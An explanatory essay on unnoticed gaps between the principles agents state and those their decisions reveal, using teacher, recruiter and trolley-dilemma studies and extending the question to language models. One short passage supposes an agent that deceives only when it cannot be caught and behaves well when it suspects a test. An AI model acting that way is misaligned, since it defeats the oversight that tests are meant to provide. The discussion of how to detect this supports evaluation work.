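# Unnoticed gaps between stated principles and behaviour, in people and in AI systems

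## What does it mean to act on a principle other than the one you state?

People can usually name a rule they think guides their decisions. Sometimes a different rule accounts for what they decide, without their realising it. Philosophers and psychologists have studied this mismatch in people for decades, and researchers now look for it in AI systems too.

Suppose a teacher tells every new class that she never accepts late work. Over a year, twelve essays reach her after the deadline. She marks five and hands seven back unread. The five came from pupils who apologised well. They came in person, looked sorry and said something about having let her down. The other seven pupils mumbled or sent a one-line email. Neither the length of the delay nor the reason made any difference. If a colleague asked her whether a good apology gets a late essay marked, she would sincerely say no. Each of the five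 felt like a special case at the time, and she has never compared all twelve.

The *professed principle* of an agent, whether a person or an AI system, is the general rule it states when asked what guides it. Its *operative principle* is the rule that best accounts for its actual verdicts or choices across cases. For example, a teacher's professed principle may be that late work is never accepted, while her operative principle is something like "accept late work from pupils who apologise well". An *unnoticed gap* is a difference between the two that the agent does not know of and so is not hiding.

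To say that the rule about apologies "best accounts for" what the teacher does is to claim only that someone who knew the rule could predict which essays she will mark, and that someone who relied on her own statement would get five of the twelve wrong. She need not have the rule stored as a sentence in her mind. An operative principle can also be something that nobody would put forward as a principle, such as a weakness for pupils who make eye contact.

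### Where the distinction comes from

The political philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), compared our sense of justice with a native speaker's sense of grammar. Speakers can tell at once whether a sentence is well formed. Linguists try to explain that ability by formulating "principles which make the same discriminations as the native speaker", and those principles go far beyond the rules in a school grammar book. Rawls presumed that morality is similar, and saw no reason to think that familiar common-sense precepts capture the judgments people make.

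John Mikhail took up the comparison in work from 2000 onwards, as did the psychologist Marc Hauser. *Reviving Rawls' Linguistic Analogy* (2006), which Hauser wrote with Liane Young and Fiery Cushman, distinguishes "expressed" from "operative" knowledge. A baseball player may be able to say that a fly ball travels in a parabola, which is expressed knowledge, but he gets to the right spot on the field using operative knowledge that he can't put into words. The grammatical example is closer to the teacher's situation. English speakers will shorten "Frank is foolish" to "Frank's foolish", but none of them shortens "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" to "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Young children follow this restriction without being taught it, and few adults could say what it is.

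The argument was against a tradition in developmental psychology, begun by Jean Piaget and extended by Lawrence Kohlberg, of studying children's morality through the principles they state. Hauser compares this to trying to discover the rule for contracting "is" by asking a child why "Where Frank's" sounds wrong. The child's answer shows what the child can say about the rule, but it may be poor evidence of what produces the child's speech.

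"Expressed principle" in this literature means roughly what "professed principle" means here. In *The Philosopher in the Theater*, Cushman and Greene use a slightly richer notion, the "explicit moral principle", which is a general moral rule that people can put into words and use in conscious reasoning. A professed principle is only the rule an agent gives when asked, so the teacher may never have reasoned from hers with an essay in front of her.

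The analogy with grammar fails in two ways. First, as Hauser points out, people may start to apply a moral principle consciously once researchers uncover it, whereas linguists who know the abstract rules of English speak no differently for knowing them. So telling the teacher about her pattern may change it. Second, a speaker who misstates a rule of English has only misdescribed her usage and has no reason to change it. The teacher, however, also holds herself to the principle she professes, and when she sees the twelve essays laid out she may well conclude that marking those five was a mistake. Cushman and Greene describe this reaction. People tend to judge it worse to push someone in front of a train than to flip a switch that drops him there, but when they recognise that the use of direct physical force swayed them, they often reject it as morally irrelevant. "I guess I was fooled," one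 participant wrote. An operative principle is therefore not automatically what the agent really believes, and philosophers disagree about whether the stated or the acted-on principle has the better claim to be.

Judging what is right also differs from doing it. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) say that they study what people perceive as right or wrong, not how people use that knowledge in daily conduct. The teacher might refuse every late essay in a questionnaire about imaginary pupils and still mark five late essays from real pupils. A claim about her operative principle has to specify which decisions it is meant to fit.

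### What else could explain the teacher's record

A gap between words and decisions is common, and most such gaps are not unnoticed ones in the sense defined above.

She might be lying. Perhaps she knows that a good apology works on her, but announces the strict rule anyway so that pupils will fear the deadline. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement that one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. A false statement that the speaker sincerely believes is therefore not a lie. She could also deceive the class without lying, by remarking truthfully that she sent back seven late essays this year and letting the pupils infer that she marked none. Either way, she has to know about the five she did mark. In the original case she doesn't know that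 her rule misdescribes her practice, so she has nothing to conceal. The distinction is less clear if she half suspects the pattern and avoids looking at her mark book, because the traditional definition covers only lies to other people, not self-deception.

Lip service is a related case. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare described people who use the word "ought" in an "inverted-commas" sense, meaning only that most people, or the recognised authorities, would say that one ought. A teacher who recites the deadline policy because it is in the staff handbook is reporting the school's principle without professing one of her own.

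Weakness of will is different because the person knows she is acting against her own judgment. A teacher would show it if, on Friday evening, she took an essay from a pupil close to tears while thinking that she should refuse it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) describes the phenomenon as free, intentional action against one's better judgment, and gives Donald Davidson's more exact version from 1970. A person acts in this way if she does one thing intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to her, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. This teacher meets all three conditions and could say so at the time. The teacher in the original case does not meet the last condition, because as she picks up each of the five essays she thinks that marking it is the right thing to do.

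*What in the world is weakness of will?* discusses Richard Holton's alternative proposal that the ordinary concept of weakness of will involves breaking a resolution, an intention to stick to a course of action in the face of temptation. A smoker who admits that smoking isn't best for her but has never planned to quit acts against her better judgment without breaking a resolution. Suppose the teacher resolves in September to refuse all late work, but each time a pupil apologises nicely, she sincerely thinks for ten minutes that this essay deserves marking. By Monday she believes in the strict rule again. She breaks her resolution without ever acting against what she judges best at the time. If she can't see that the apologies change her judgment, she has an unnoticed gap as well as a habit of giving in.

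A teacher who seems to break her stated principle may have changed her mind. Suppose she refuses all late work in the autumn, decides over Christmas that deadlines do less good than she thought, and from January accepts late work and says so. Her stated principle and her practice changed together, so an observer would find a gap only by comparing what she said in September with how she marked in February. Collecting the stated principle and the decisions close together in time avoids this mistake.

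The principles people profess may partly reflect the cases they judged just before. Cushman and Greene report a study of about 280 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy, who judged two dilemmas about a runaway boxcar. In one, the agent throws a man in front of it to save five others. In the other, the agent switches it onto a side-track, where it kills one person instead of five. The researchers then asked whether participants endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm used as a means as worse than harm that is only a foreseen side effect. Those who had seen the switching case first were about 30% more likely to endorse the doctrine, and the effect was just as strong among ethics specialists with a PhD.

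Random inconsistency is another possible explanation. Perhaps the teacher marks some late essays and returns others with no pattern, and would pick a different five if she went through the same twelve again. Her practice still contradicts her statement, but she isn't following a second rule. The best available description is that she marks a bit under half. An operative principle requires some feature of the cases to predict the verdicts, including those on new essays. The match between apologies and acceptance could well be a coincidence with twelve essays, but that would be much less likely with a hundred.

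The last rival explanation, unspoken exceptions, is the most frequent source of false alarms. Suppose the teacher marks a late essay from a pupil who spent the week in hospital. She said "never", but she did not mean to include cases like this, and her class did not think she did. Hauser cites the philosopher Bernard Gert's observation that moral rules have exceptions like any others. Every culture generally forbids killing, and many if not all recognise conditions that permit or at least justify it. A principle with unspoken exceptions describes what the agent does incompletely, but she can fill in the rest. If asked about the pupil in hospital, the teacher will say at once that illness is different, and she will give the same answer whenever she is asked again.

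The apology case fails that test, since she would deny that apologies are an exception. But when shown her five acceptances, she may well give a different reason for each, such as a broken printer or a late bus. Any record of decisions can be made to fit any rule if the person who holds the rule may add exceptions afterwards. A genuine exception has to apply to everybody it covers. If she returned an essay from another pupil whose printer had also broken, but who explained it badly, then the broken printer was not her reason for accepting the first pupil's essay.

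### What the agent fails to notice

To say that the teacher "doesn't notice" the gap could mean several things, and they come apart.

She may not notice which factor moved her. She knows that she marked Amir's essay and returned Ben's unmarked, and she thinks the reason was Amir's cold, when it was his apology. She may also not notice that her two verdicts conflict. Amir and Ben gave her the same excuse three weeks apart, and she had either forgotten the first case by the time she dealt with the second, or she remembers both but has never noticed that they were alike. Finally, she may not notice that her verdicts conflict with her principle, because it doesn't occur to her as she marks Amir's essay that she is accepting late work.

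An agent can miss any one of these while seeing the others. If a teacher marked every late essay, her decisions would be consistent with each other, but each would contradict her stated rule of never marking late work. A teacher who admits that she made five exceptions knows she broke her principle, but may still be wrong about what the five had in common. Hauser and colleagues asked participants to justify contrasting verdicts on similar dilemmas, and the answers showed some of the same variety. Some participants wrote that they didn't know how to explain the difference. Others defended one verdict by counting lives and the other by an absolute rule against killing, and didn't resolve the conflict between those reasons.

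These failures also need different evidence. The teacher may see that she treated similar cases differently just by comparing Amir's essay with Ben's. She still won't know why, and her first guess may be no better than her original explanation. Finding the factor responsible requires comparing cases that differ only in the apology, and she isn't especially well placed to do that from memory.

### Language models

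The same questions arise for language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. A language model takes in text and produces a continuation, one small piece at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of human writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts that writing well. They then train it to act as a helpful assistant, often according to principles they have written down, such as honesty or even-handedness. As with the teacher, an observer can ask the finished model what principles it follows and get its verdicts on concrete cases. The observer can also have the model write out its reasoning before it answers.

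This process doesn't guarantee that a model's statements and verdicts will agree. A model can learn to state a principle well from text that discusses principles, and learn to decide cases from quite different text, which shows the many ways people actually decide them. Suppose a school uses a model to sort requests for extensions. Staff ask it whether the wording of an apology should count, and it answers no. They then give it a hundred pairs of requests, identical except for the apology, and it grants the gracefully worded ones more often. The model has the same gap as the teacher, but it is much easier to study, because staff can put each request to it in a fresh conversation, with no memory of the others, and repeat the test as often as they like.

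When we say that the teacher notices something, we suggest that she is aware of it. There is no agreed test for whether a language model is aware of anything, but researchers can check whether it is able to report the factor that shifts its verdicts. Saying that a model does not notice a gap therefore means only that, when asked, it omits the factor or denies its influence. It might do so because no information about the factor is available to whatever produces its answers, or because its training discouraged it from admitting such things, and a single denial looks the same in both cases. The teacher's colleague faces a similar problem, but he can also draw on her facial expressions and his years of knowing her.

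## How can anyone find out which principle an agent acts on?

The agent's own statement is in doubt, so the evidence has to come from its decisions. Investigators can collect many decisions and estimate how much each factor influenced them. They can also change one factor in a case and see whether the decision changes. Both methods work on people and language models.

Suppose a company wants to know how one of its recruiters chooses whom to interview. She says, and believes, that experience counts for 60% of her decision, an aptitude test score for 40%, and the applicant's university for nothing.

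### Estimating the weights from many decisions

Psychologists call the first method *policy capturing* or judgment analysis, which Stewart (2022) treats as two names for the same procedure. *Creating Mathematical Models of Judgment Processes* describes a version that grew out of planning for an Air Force system to match people to jobs. A policy maker scores a series of possible assignments by their value. Analysts then derive a regression equation, the formula that best predicts those scores from the facts of each case, so the policy maker never has to say how much weight each fact gets.

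The company does the same with 800 of the recruiter's past files. For each file it records whether the applicant had relevant experience, a high test score and a degree from an elite university, and whether she accepted the applicant for interview. The formula that best fits her decisions is:

acceptance rate = 0.10 + 0.30 (experience) + 0.20 (high test score) + 0.25 (elite university)

Each factor equals 1 if the applicant has it and 0 otherwise, which gives these rates:

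| The applicant has | Other university | Elite university |
|---|---|---|
| neither experience nor a high score | 10% | 35% |
| a high score only | 30% | 55% |
| experience only | 40% | 65% |
| experience and a high score | 60% | 85% |

To compare the formula with what she says, the company converts the formula's weights into shares of their total, 0.75. Experience has 0.30/0.75, or 40%, the test score has 27% and the university has 33%. The university therefore counts for more than the test score, although she said it counts for nothing.

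This changes who gets an interview. If she divided the same total of 0.75 in the proportions she states, she would accept 55% of applicants with experience alone and 40% of those with a high score and an elite degree but no experience. She actually accepts 40% of the first group and 55% of the second.

The gap between her 60% and the formula's 40% for experience calls for some caution, because the weight on experience depends on where the company draws the line between experienced and inexperienced applicants, and she may have had a different line in mind. Her claim about the university is easier to check, because changing the scale can't turn a weight of 0.25 into zero.

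Real applicants are harder to learn from because their qualities tend to occur together. Suppose that 80% of the elite graduates have high scores but only 20% of the others do, and that experience is equally common in both groups. The recruiter will then accept elite graduates 37 percentage points more often, with 12 of those points due to their scores. Regression can separate the two influences by comparing applicants with the same score. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* argues for measuring importance by the raw regression weight, because it gives the expected change in the rating per unit change in a factor and stays the same when the correlations between factors change. But if every elite graduate had a high score and nobody else did, no calculation could separate the two influences.

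Regression also can't account for a factor that nobody recorded. Perhaps elite graduates write better cover letters and the recruiter is responding to the letters. The company could add the quality of the letters to its formula, but it might still be missing another factor.

One way to test estimated weights is to see whether they predict decisions that weren't used to estimate them. *Comparing the Efficacy of Policy-Capturing Weights and Direct Estimates* tested this on job choices. Some participants stated how much each of 14 job attributes mattered to them, while researchers estimated other participants' weights by regression. Three weeks later, all of them chose among hypothetical job offers. The regression weights predicted better when the researchers assumed that strength in one attribute doesn't make up for weakness in another, but the stated weights did better in another comparison.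 Estimated weights are therefore not necessarily a better guide than stated ones, and how well people can report their own weights is a separate question.

### Changing one factor at a time

A *matched pair* is two cases that are alike except for the factor under test. The company takes 100 files and prepares two versions of each, one with an elite university and one with an ordinary university, keeping the experience, test score and cover letter the same. The recruiter sees the two versions weeks apart, mixed in with other files, because she would guess the purpose if she saw them side by side.

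She accepts 28 applicants in both versions and rejects 33 in both. She accepts another 32 only in the version with the elite university, and 7 only in the version without it.

The 61 files on which she gave the same answer twice show no effect in either direction, so the question is whether a split of 32 to 7 could be chance. If the university made no difference, each of the 39 reversals would be like the toss of a fair coin, and about half would go each way. The psychologist Quinn McNemar published the standard test for this situation in 1947. It takes the difference between the two numbers, squares it and divides by their sum:

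(32 − 7)² / (32 + 7) = 625 / 39 ≈ 16

In 39 fair tosses, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of √39, or about 6.2. The observed difference of 25 is four times that, and squaring four gives the 16. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times, so p is well below 0.001.

She accepts 25 more files out of 100 when they list the elite university, which agrees with the 0.25 in the regression. A small p-value alone wouldn't show how large the effect is. The cover letters can't explain the difference, because each letter was the same in both versions of a matched pair.

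### Why no single decision shows the influence

Suppose the recruiter accepts an experienced applicant with a high score and an elite degree, and gives the experience and the score as her reasons. These are good reasons, and she accepts 60% of equally qualified applicants from ordinary universities. The decision is consistent with her stated principle. When she rejects someone from an ordinary university, she can usually find a weakness in the file that would explain the rejection too.

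The university's influence is the difference between what she decided and what she would have decided if the file had named a different university. In her normal work, she sees only one version of each applicant's file. She might notice a warm feeling when she reads a famous university's name, but she couldn't tell whether it changed her decision. If she asks herself whether she would have decided the same way without it, "yes" is correct for 61 of the 100 files.

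Even her decisions on both versions of one file wouldn't show whether the university had affected that applicant's result. She reversed herself in the unexpected direction seven times, presumably because her judgment varies a little from day to day. A similar number of the 32 expected reversals may also be due to chance, and the company can't tell which. It knows that the university affected her decisions overall, but it can't name an applicant who got an interview because of it.

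### What exactly differs between the two cases?

Moral dilemmas are harder to match than files. Cushman, Young and Hauser, in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006), tested three principles with 18 matched pairs of stories. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, which slows the boxcar and saves five people. Three other stories each change one detail. Jeff lets the man fall by not pulling a lever, Frank pushes him by hand, and Dennis diverts the boxcar onto another track, where the man falls in front of it only as a side effect. The 332 participants rated each act or omission on a seven-point scale from forbidden to obligatory. Their ratings differed significantly in the expected direction in 17 of the 18 pairs.

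The researchers took the difference between Frank and Evan to be physical contact. But Frank also uses the force of his own muscles against the man, and Evan doesn't. In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) tested these two explanations with four versions of the footbridge story. The agent pushes the man with his hands, pushes him with a pole, uses a switch to open a trapdoor while standing beside him, or uses the switch from a distance. Participants judged pushing with a pole to be less acceptable than using the nearby switch. They gave no significantly different judgments for hands and pole, or for the near and distant switches. Greene and colleagues concluded that the effect earlier attributed to contact was due to "personal force".

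So a matched pair can reliably show that people treat two cases differently while the investigator misdescribes the difference, and repeating the same pair doesn't correct the mistake. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in 45 countries. In every country, people were more willing to sacrifice one person for five by flipping a switch than by pushing someone off a footbridge. The pattern is very secure, but the two dilemmas differ in several ways, and repeating them in more countries doesn't show which difference matters. New pairs can help identify it. For example, if the company suspects that its recruiter responds to signs of a wealthy background, it could test this with an expensive university that has no great reputation.

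Readers can also make different assumptions about two cases whose stated details match. Greene and his colleagues asked participants what they thought would really happen if somebody tried to stop a trolley as described in the story. Those who expected a worse result than the one in the story rated the act as less acceptable. The recruiter may also assume that an elite graduate is cleverer than the test score shows. The university then still influences her decision, contrary to what she says, but more information about each applicant's ability might reduce the effect.

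Each participant in the first experiment judged both halves of a pair, but each participant in the second judged only one version of the footbridge story, so nobody in the second could adjust one answer to match another. The second design can show that a factor affects people on average, but not which of them it affects, which limits its use for finding an individual's principle.

### Different rules can fit the same decisions

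Any finite set of decisions fits more than one rule. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined "grue" to cover green things examined before a certain date and blue things not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the two descriptions differ only for emeralds that nobody has examined yet.

Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about the rules people follow in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). If someone has never added numbers as large as 57, her past sums fit both ordinary addition and "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If she now answers 125 to 68 + 57, that rules out quaddition, but she could still be following a rule that departs from addition at some higher number. On Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein,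 more evidence wouldn't solve the problem, because nothing in her past behaviour or her mind seems to fix which rule she meant. If that is right, her own assurance that she meant addition doesn't settle it either.

Rules about conduct raise the same problem in a less artificial form. Suppose an agent has told the truth in 500 cases, and somebody could have checked each one. Its record fits "never deceive" and "never deceive when it could be found out" equally well. Telling the two rules apart requires a case in which lying would benefit the agent and the agent believes that nobody could discover the lie. If the agent lies, "never deceive" is not its rule. If it tells the truth, it hasn't broken the narrower rule, which doesn't require anyone to lie, but that rule no longer explains why the agent was honest.

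It is hard to test whether an agent would lie when it thinks the lie is undetectable. The investigator has to be able to detect the lie, and an agent that suspects a test may behave as it does when people are checking. Even if the agent is honest in a convincing test, its rule might be to deceive only when a lie is undetectable and worth more than a million pounds. Further tests can rule out any rule that would lead to a different decision in some case, but other rules will always fit the results. Investigators therefore have to choose which rules to test, and it makes sense to start with fairly simple ones that would lead to harm if the agent followed them.

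Economists meet this problem when they infer what people want from what they buy. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing language models with economists' methods, including one based on a theorem by Sydney Afriat. If a buyer's choices at different prices satisfy a certain consistency condition, then some utility function, a numerical ranking of the possible purchases, accounts for all of them. A buyer violates the condition by revealing a preference for one basket over another and elsewhere buying the second when the first would have cost less. But Andrews notes that many different utility functions may fit the same finite set of choices. Passing the test therefore doesn't show which goal a model is pursuing, and that goal could be a terrible one.

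### Fitting a rule and following it

"Never deceive" and its narrower rival lead to different decisions in some possible case, but other pairs of rules never do. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two Danish schools that teach English from different grammar books. The books contain different rules but allow exactly the same sentences, and the boys from both schools end up sounding alike. Both sets of rules *fit* the speech of every boy, but each set *guides* only the boys who learned it. For Quine, a rule guides a speaker only if the speaker knows it and can state it. A rule can fit behaviour without being known, as the law of falling bodies fits the motion of a falling stone.

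By that standard, the company's formula fits the recruiter's decisions but doesn't guide them, and calling it her operative principle means only that it fits. Some descriptions of the method suggest more. *Policy-Capturing* (2017), for example, presents it as a way of revealing decision makers' "implicit" models. The linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar but bolder claim about grammar, that speakers have one particular set of rules in mind even though they can't state them. Quine didn't rule this out, but he asked what evidence could favour one set of rules over another that allows the same sentences. Collecting more sentences can't help, and neither can asking the speakers, since it isn't yet clear what the question means. He suggested looking for other behaviour, such as which transformations of a sentence speakers will accept. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King says most people think Chomsky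 answered Quine adequately, but argues that he didn't.

Quine's suggestion is useful for the recruiter. She might give elite graduates extra credit after assessing the rest of the file, or the name of the university might make her read everything after it more generously. Both processes could produce the same acceptance rates, in which case another thousand ordinary files wouldn't distinguish them. The company could move the university to the last page and ask her to rate the applicant's experience before she gets there. If the elite graduates' advantage disappears, it probably came from generous reading. The distinction matters because putting the university last would correct generous reading but wouldn't stop her from giving extra credit.

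Matched pairs of dilemmas in moral psychology also show that verdicts differ without showing why. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* considers why people might find killing someone indirectly more acceptable than killing them directly. The direct version may provoke a stronger aversion to causing harm, the indirect version may make saving more lives seem more compelling, or both may be true. All three explanations predict the same difference in verdicts.

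Researchers have also looked for evidence in the brain. Many people can state the rule that harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions, and Cushman and Greene describe an imaging study that tested whether people apply it when judging such cases. The study focused on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region associated with deliberately applying abstract rules. If people use the rule to excuse omissions, those who excuse omissions most should show the most activity there when judging them. Instead, activity was higher in people who condemned omissions. This counts against the idea that the stated rule produced the verdicts, but it isn't conclusive, because one brain region can take part in many kinds of thinking.

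### A factor may matter in one case and not in another

A matched pair shows what effect a factor has in that pair, but the effect may differ in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses an example by the philosopher James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels expects us to agree that Smith behaves no worse than Jones. From this one pair, he concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

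Shelly Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected that this form of argument assumes that a factor with any moral relevance must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Given another pair in which the killing does seem much worse than the letting die, the same reasoning would prove the opposite conclusion. Kagan thought the argument also assumed that the moral status of an act is a sum, to which each factor contributes separately, and asked why the factors should add rather than, say, multiply. If they multiply and one of them is zero, changing another makes no difference.

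Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, thinks that only a naive kind of addition is at fault. He discusses Kant's view that happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if she is vicious. Naive addition can't represent this view because it gives happiness the same value in both cases. Brown shows that it can be represented by a more careful definition of addition, which avoids counting overlapping parts twice. This definition preserves the idea that values add up, but it doesn't make Rachels's inference valid, since a difference found in one pair of cases still need not be found in another.

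Kagan criticised an argument about what matters morally, but an investigator can make the same mistake when asking what an agent responds to. For another recruiter, an elite university might add 40 percentage points for applicants with low test scores but only 10 for those with high scores. Her decisions on a balanced set of files can produce the same formula as before, with a weight of 0.25 on the university. A company that tested her with a few high-scoring applicants might find no effect and wrongly clear her. It could find the difference by estimating separate effects for high and low scorers, or by adding a term for the combination of an elite university and a low score. The formula would still be a sum, much as Brown's values are.

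Experiments on moral judgment have found that the effect of one factor can depend on another. In one experiment, Greene and colleagues found that personal force made an act seem worse only when the agent intended the harm as a means to his goal. Participants judged running across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, knowing that this would knock a man off it, no less acceptable than killing someone by diverting a trolley. They judged deliberately pushing the man out of the way less acceptable. *Moral judgment reloaded* (Christensen, Flexas and colleagues, 2014) used 46 dilemmas and found that judgments depended on four factors and on interactions between them. The size of an effect can also vary between scenarios. In the 2006 study by Cushman and colleagues, the difference in ratings between a harmful act and a harmful omission ranged from about a quarter of a point in one pair to 1.7 points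 in another.

More pairs can show where a factor matters and how much, but nobody can test every combination. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 kinds of case, and twenty give more than a million. An investigator can at best draw the pairs from the kinds of case where somebody will rely on the answer. If the company tests its recruiter only on applicants for senior jobs, it will learn little about how she treats school leavers.

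## Can people state the principles behind their own judgments?

Matched pairs can show which factors change people's verdicts. To find out whether people are aware of these factors, researchers ask them to explain their verdicts and check whether the explanations could account for the verdicts. Hauser and colleagues did this in 2003 and early 2004 with about 5,000 visitors to a website called the Moral Sense Test.

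Two of the stories were versions of the switch and footbridge dilemmas. Denise, a passenger on a runaway train, can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. Frank can save the five by shoving a large man off a footbridge. The researchers counted only each person's answer to the first story they read, so that no earlier story could influence it. Of those who read Denise's story first, 89% thought it permissible for her to turn the train, while only 11% of those who read Frank's first thought it permissible for him to shove the man.

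Frank touches his victim, exposes him to a new danger instead of redirecting an existing one, and needs the man's body to stop the train. Denise does none of these things. Two more stories isolate the use of the man's body. Ned can throw a switch that sends the train onto a side track, where it will hit a heavy man and slow down, giving the five time to escape. Oscar can throw the same switch, but on his side track a heavy object will slow the train, and a man is standing in front of it. Ned harms the man as a means, while Oscar harms him as a side effect. Among participants, 56% judged it permissible for Ned to throw the switch and 72% judged it permissible for Oscar, a difference in the direction the doctrine of double effect predicts.

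Participants then explained some of their verdicts, with no time limit and the stories in front of them. The researchers examined the explanations of 597 people who had allowed Denise's act and condemned Frank's. They accepted any explanation that gave a factual difference between the cases as the reason, however trivial. They set aside 267 answers that were blank or relied on an added assumption, such as that a man's body couldn't stop a train. Of the remaining 330 people, 70% named no factual difference.

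People who had read some moral philosophy gave a sufficient reason in 41% of cases, and others did in 27%. The two groups gave almost the same verdicts on Denise and Frank, so reading philosophy may have helped people describe a difference that others responded to just as strongly. It may also have affected some verdicts, because the philosophy readers' verdicts on Ned and Oscar were further apart (53% and 78%) than other people's (57% and 70%).

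Few people judge Ned and Oscar differently when they read both stories in one sitting. The researchers therefore wrote to people who had read only one story and asked them to judge the other, on average 20 weeks after the first. Of the 207 who replied, 68 said that Oscar's act was permissible but Ned's was not. The researchers discarded the explanations that 45 of these people gave, and 20 of the remaining 23 named no difference between the cases.

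### How much do the exclusions matter?

Hauser and colleagues excluded 45% of the explanations about Denise and Frank and 66% of those about Ned and Oscar. The share of the 597 people who failed to explain their verdicts on Denise and Frank could therefore be anywhere from 39%, if everyone excluded knew their real reasons, to 83%, if none of them did. For Ned and Oscar, the range is 29% to 96%.

Some of the excluded people probably did know why they judged as they did. Doubting that a body would stop a train is a sensible reason for not pushing somebody in front of one, and Greene and colleagues found that such doubts affect verdicts. A blank answer might only mean that the participant was tired of the questionnaire.

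However, some of the added assumptions seem invented. Cushman and colleagues counted how often people explained a difference in their verdicts by adding facts to a story or claiming to have made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button. People did so for 5% of the pairs that contrasted an act with an omission and 9% of the pairs that contrasted a means with a side effect. Several stories appeared in both kinds of pair, so if the stories had prompted these assumptions and mistakes, the rates should have been about the same. People seem to have added assumptions more often when they couldn't find another reason.

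Another weakness of the follow-up on Ned and Oscar is that some people may have answered inconsistently over the 20 weeks, in which case they had no principle to report. The researchers contacted only people whose first answer left room for a split in the expected direction, so they couldn't count splits in the other direction and subtract them, as the company did with its recruiter. Still, the observed rate of 33% doesn't require much random answering. If nobody split the pair the other way, the 16-point gap between the original percentages would lead 22% of those who had allowed Oscar's act to condemn Ned's, and 36% of those who had condemned Ned's act to allow Oscar's. But with only 23 explanations, Hauser and colleagues could estimate only that between 2% and 34% of people who see a difference between Ned and Oscar could explain it.

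The request to "justify" a verdict is also ambiguous. Someone who suspects he reached his verdict because the thought of shoving the man repelled him may leave this out if he doesn't think it is a good enough reason to let five people die.

### Hauser's misconduct and later studies

In 2010, Harvard found Hauser responsible for eight instances of scientific misconduct, and he resigned the following year. The US Office of Research Integrity concluded in 2012 that he had fabricated and falsified data. These findings concerned his experiments on monkeys, not the web studies of moral judgment, and Cushman and Young, rather than Hauser, coded the explanations about the trains. Even so, his misconduct is a reason to check which of the results other researchers have reproduced.

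People reliably judge it more permissible for Denise to turn the train than for Frank to shove the man. Lombrozo (2009), in *The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment*, gave slightly altered versions of the two stories to 336 people, mostly students at Berkeley. People who read only one story rated its permissibility on a scale from 1 to 6, and the average was 4.42 for turning the train and 2.39 for shoving the man. The Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories that run studies together, repeated the experiments of Greene and colleagues in 45 countries. Personal force affected judgments in every group of countries, although outside the West it was unclear whether its effect depended on the agent's intention.

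The difference between Ned and Oscar is less certain. *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) combined 101 studies with 24,058 participants. In studies where each person rated both kinds of case, people judged harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect, by 0.71 standard deviations if the means involved personal contact and 0.24 if it didn't. Two later studies of stories like Ned's and Oscar's found no difference, with 89% of participants allowing each act in one study and 77% in the other. Feltz and May think these studies were probably too small to detect a real but weak effect. They also suggest that the distinction might matter a great deal to some people and not at all to others, which would produce a weak effect on average.

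These studies reproduce the verdicts but not the failure to explain them. Hauser co-authored both the 2006 and 2007 studies of explanations, so there is less independent evidence that people can't state the distinction between means and side effects than that the distinction affects their verdicts.

### Some principles are easier to state than others

Cushman and colleagues also asked people to explain some of their verdicts on the 18 matched pairs. These pairs tested an action principle (harmful acts are worse than omissions), a contact principle (harm by touch is worse) and an intention principle (harm as a means is worse). The coders classified 526 explanations, some of which belonged in more than one category:

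| The explanation | Action | Contact | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| named a difference that fits the verdicts | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| expressed uncertainty about how to justify them | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| denied any moral difference between the cases | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| added facts or claimed a mistake | 10% | 32% | 29% |

These percentages include the people who added assumptions, so excluding them can't have produced the contrast between principles. The contrast also remained when the researchers adjusted for how far apart the ratings in each pair were, so it wasn't simply that people found larger differences easier to explain.

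The 81% may still overstate how many people used the action principle to reach their verdicts. Participants saw the two stories side by side when they explained themselves, so they could have worked out the difference then, as a stranger could. The method is therefore better at showing that people lack access to a principle than that they have it. The problem is especially clear with the contact principle. Some people, like the participant who felt "fooled", rejected it minutes later, so they are unlikely to have reasoned from it.

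Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, suggest that the intention principle is hard to state because people may have no moral rule about means and side effects. They may instead see an agent who uses a harm as a means as intending it more, and then judge him by how much he seems to have intended. To test this kind of account, Cushman and Young removed the moral question from their stories. In one original story, a driver taking five sick people to hospital knocks a climber off a cliff road with a cord hanging from his car. In the altered version, he is driving to the theatre and knocks off a rock. They found that the distinctions still affected people's judgments of what the driver caused or intended.

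People who treat acts as worse than omissions can state their principle more easily. Cushman and Young describe a 1991 study by Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron, in which most such people said that the act caused the harm in a way that the omission didn't. This is independent evidence that people can describe the distinction. It doesn't show that the reason they gave produced their judgment, because people also tend to see someone as more of a cause when they already think he behaved badly.

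### Do people only guess at their reasons?

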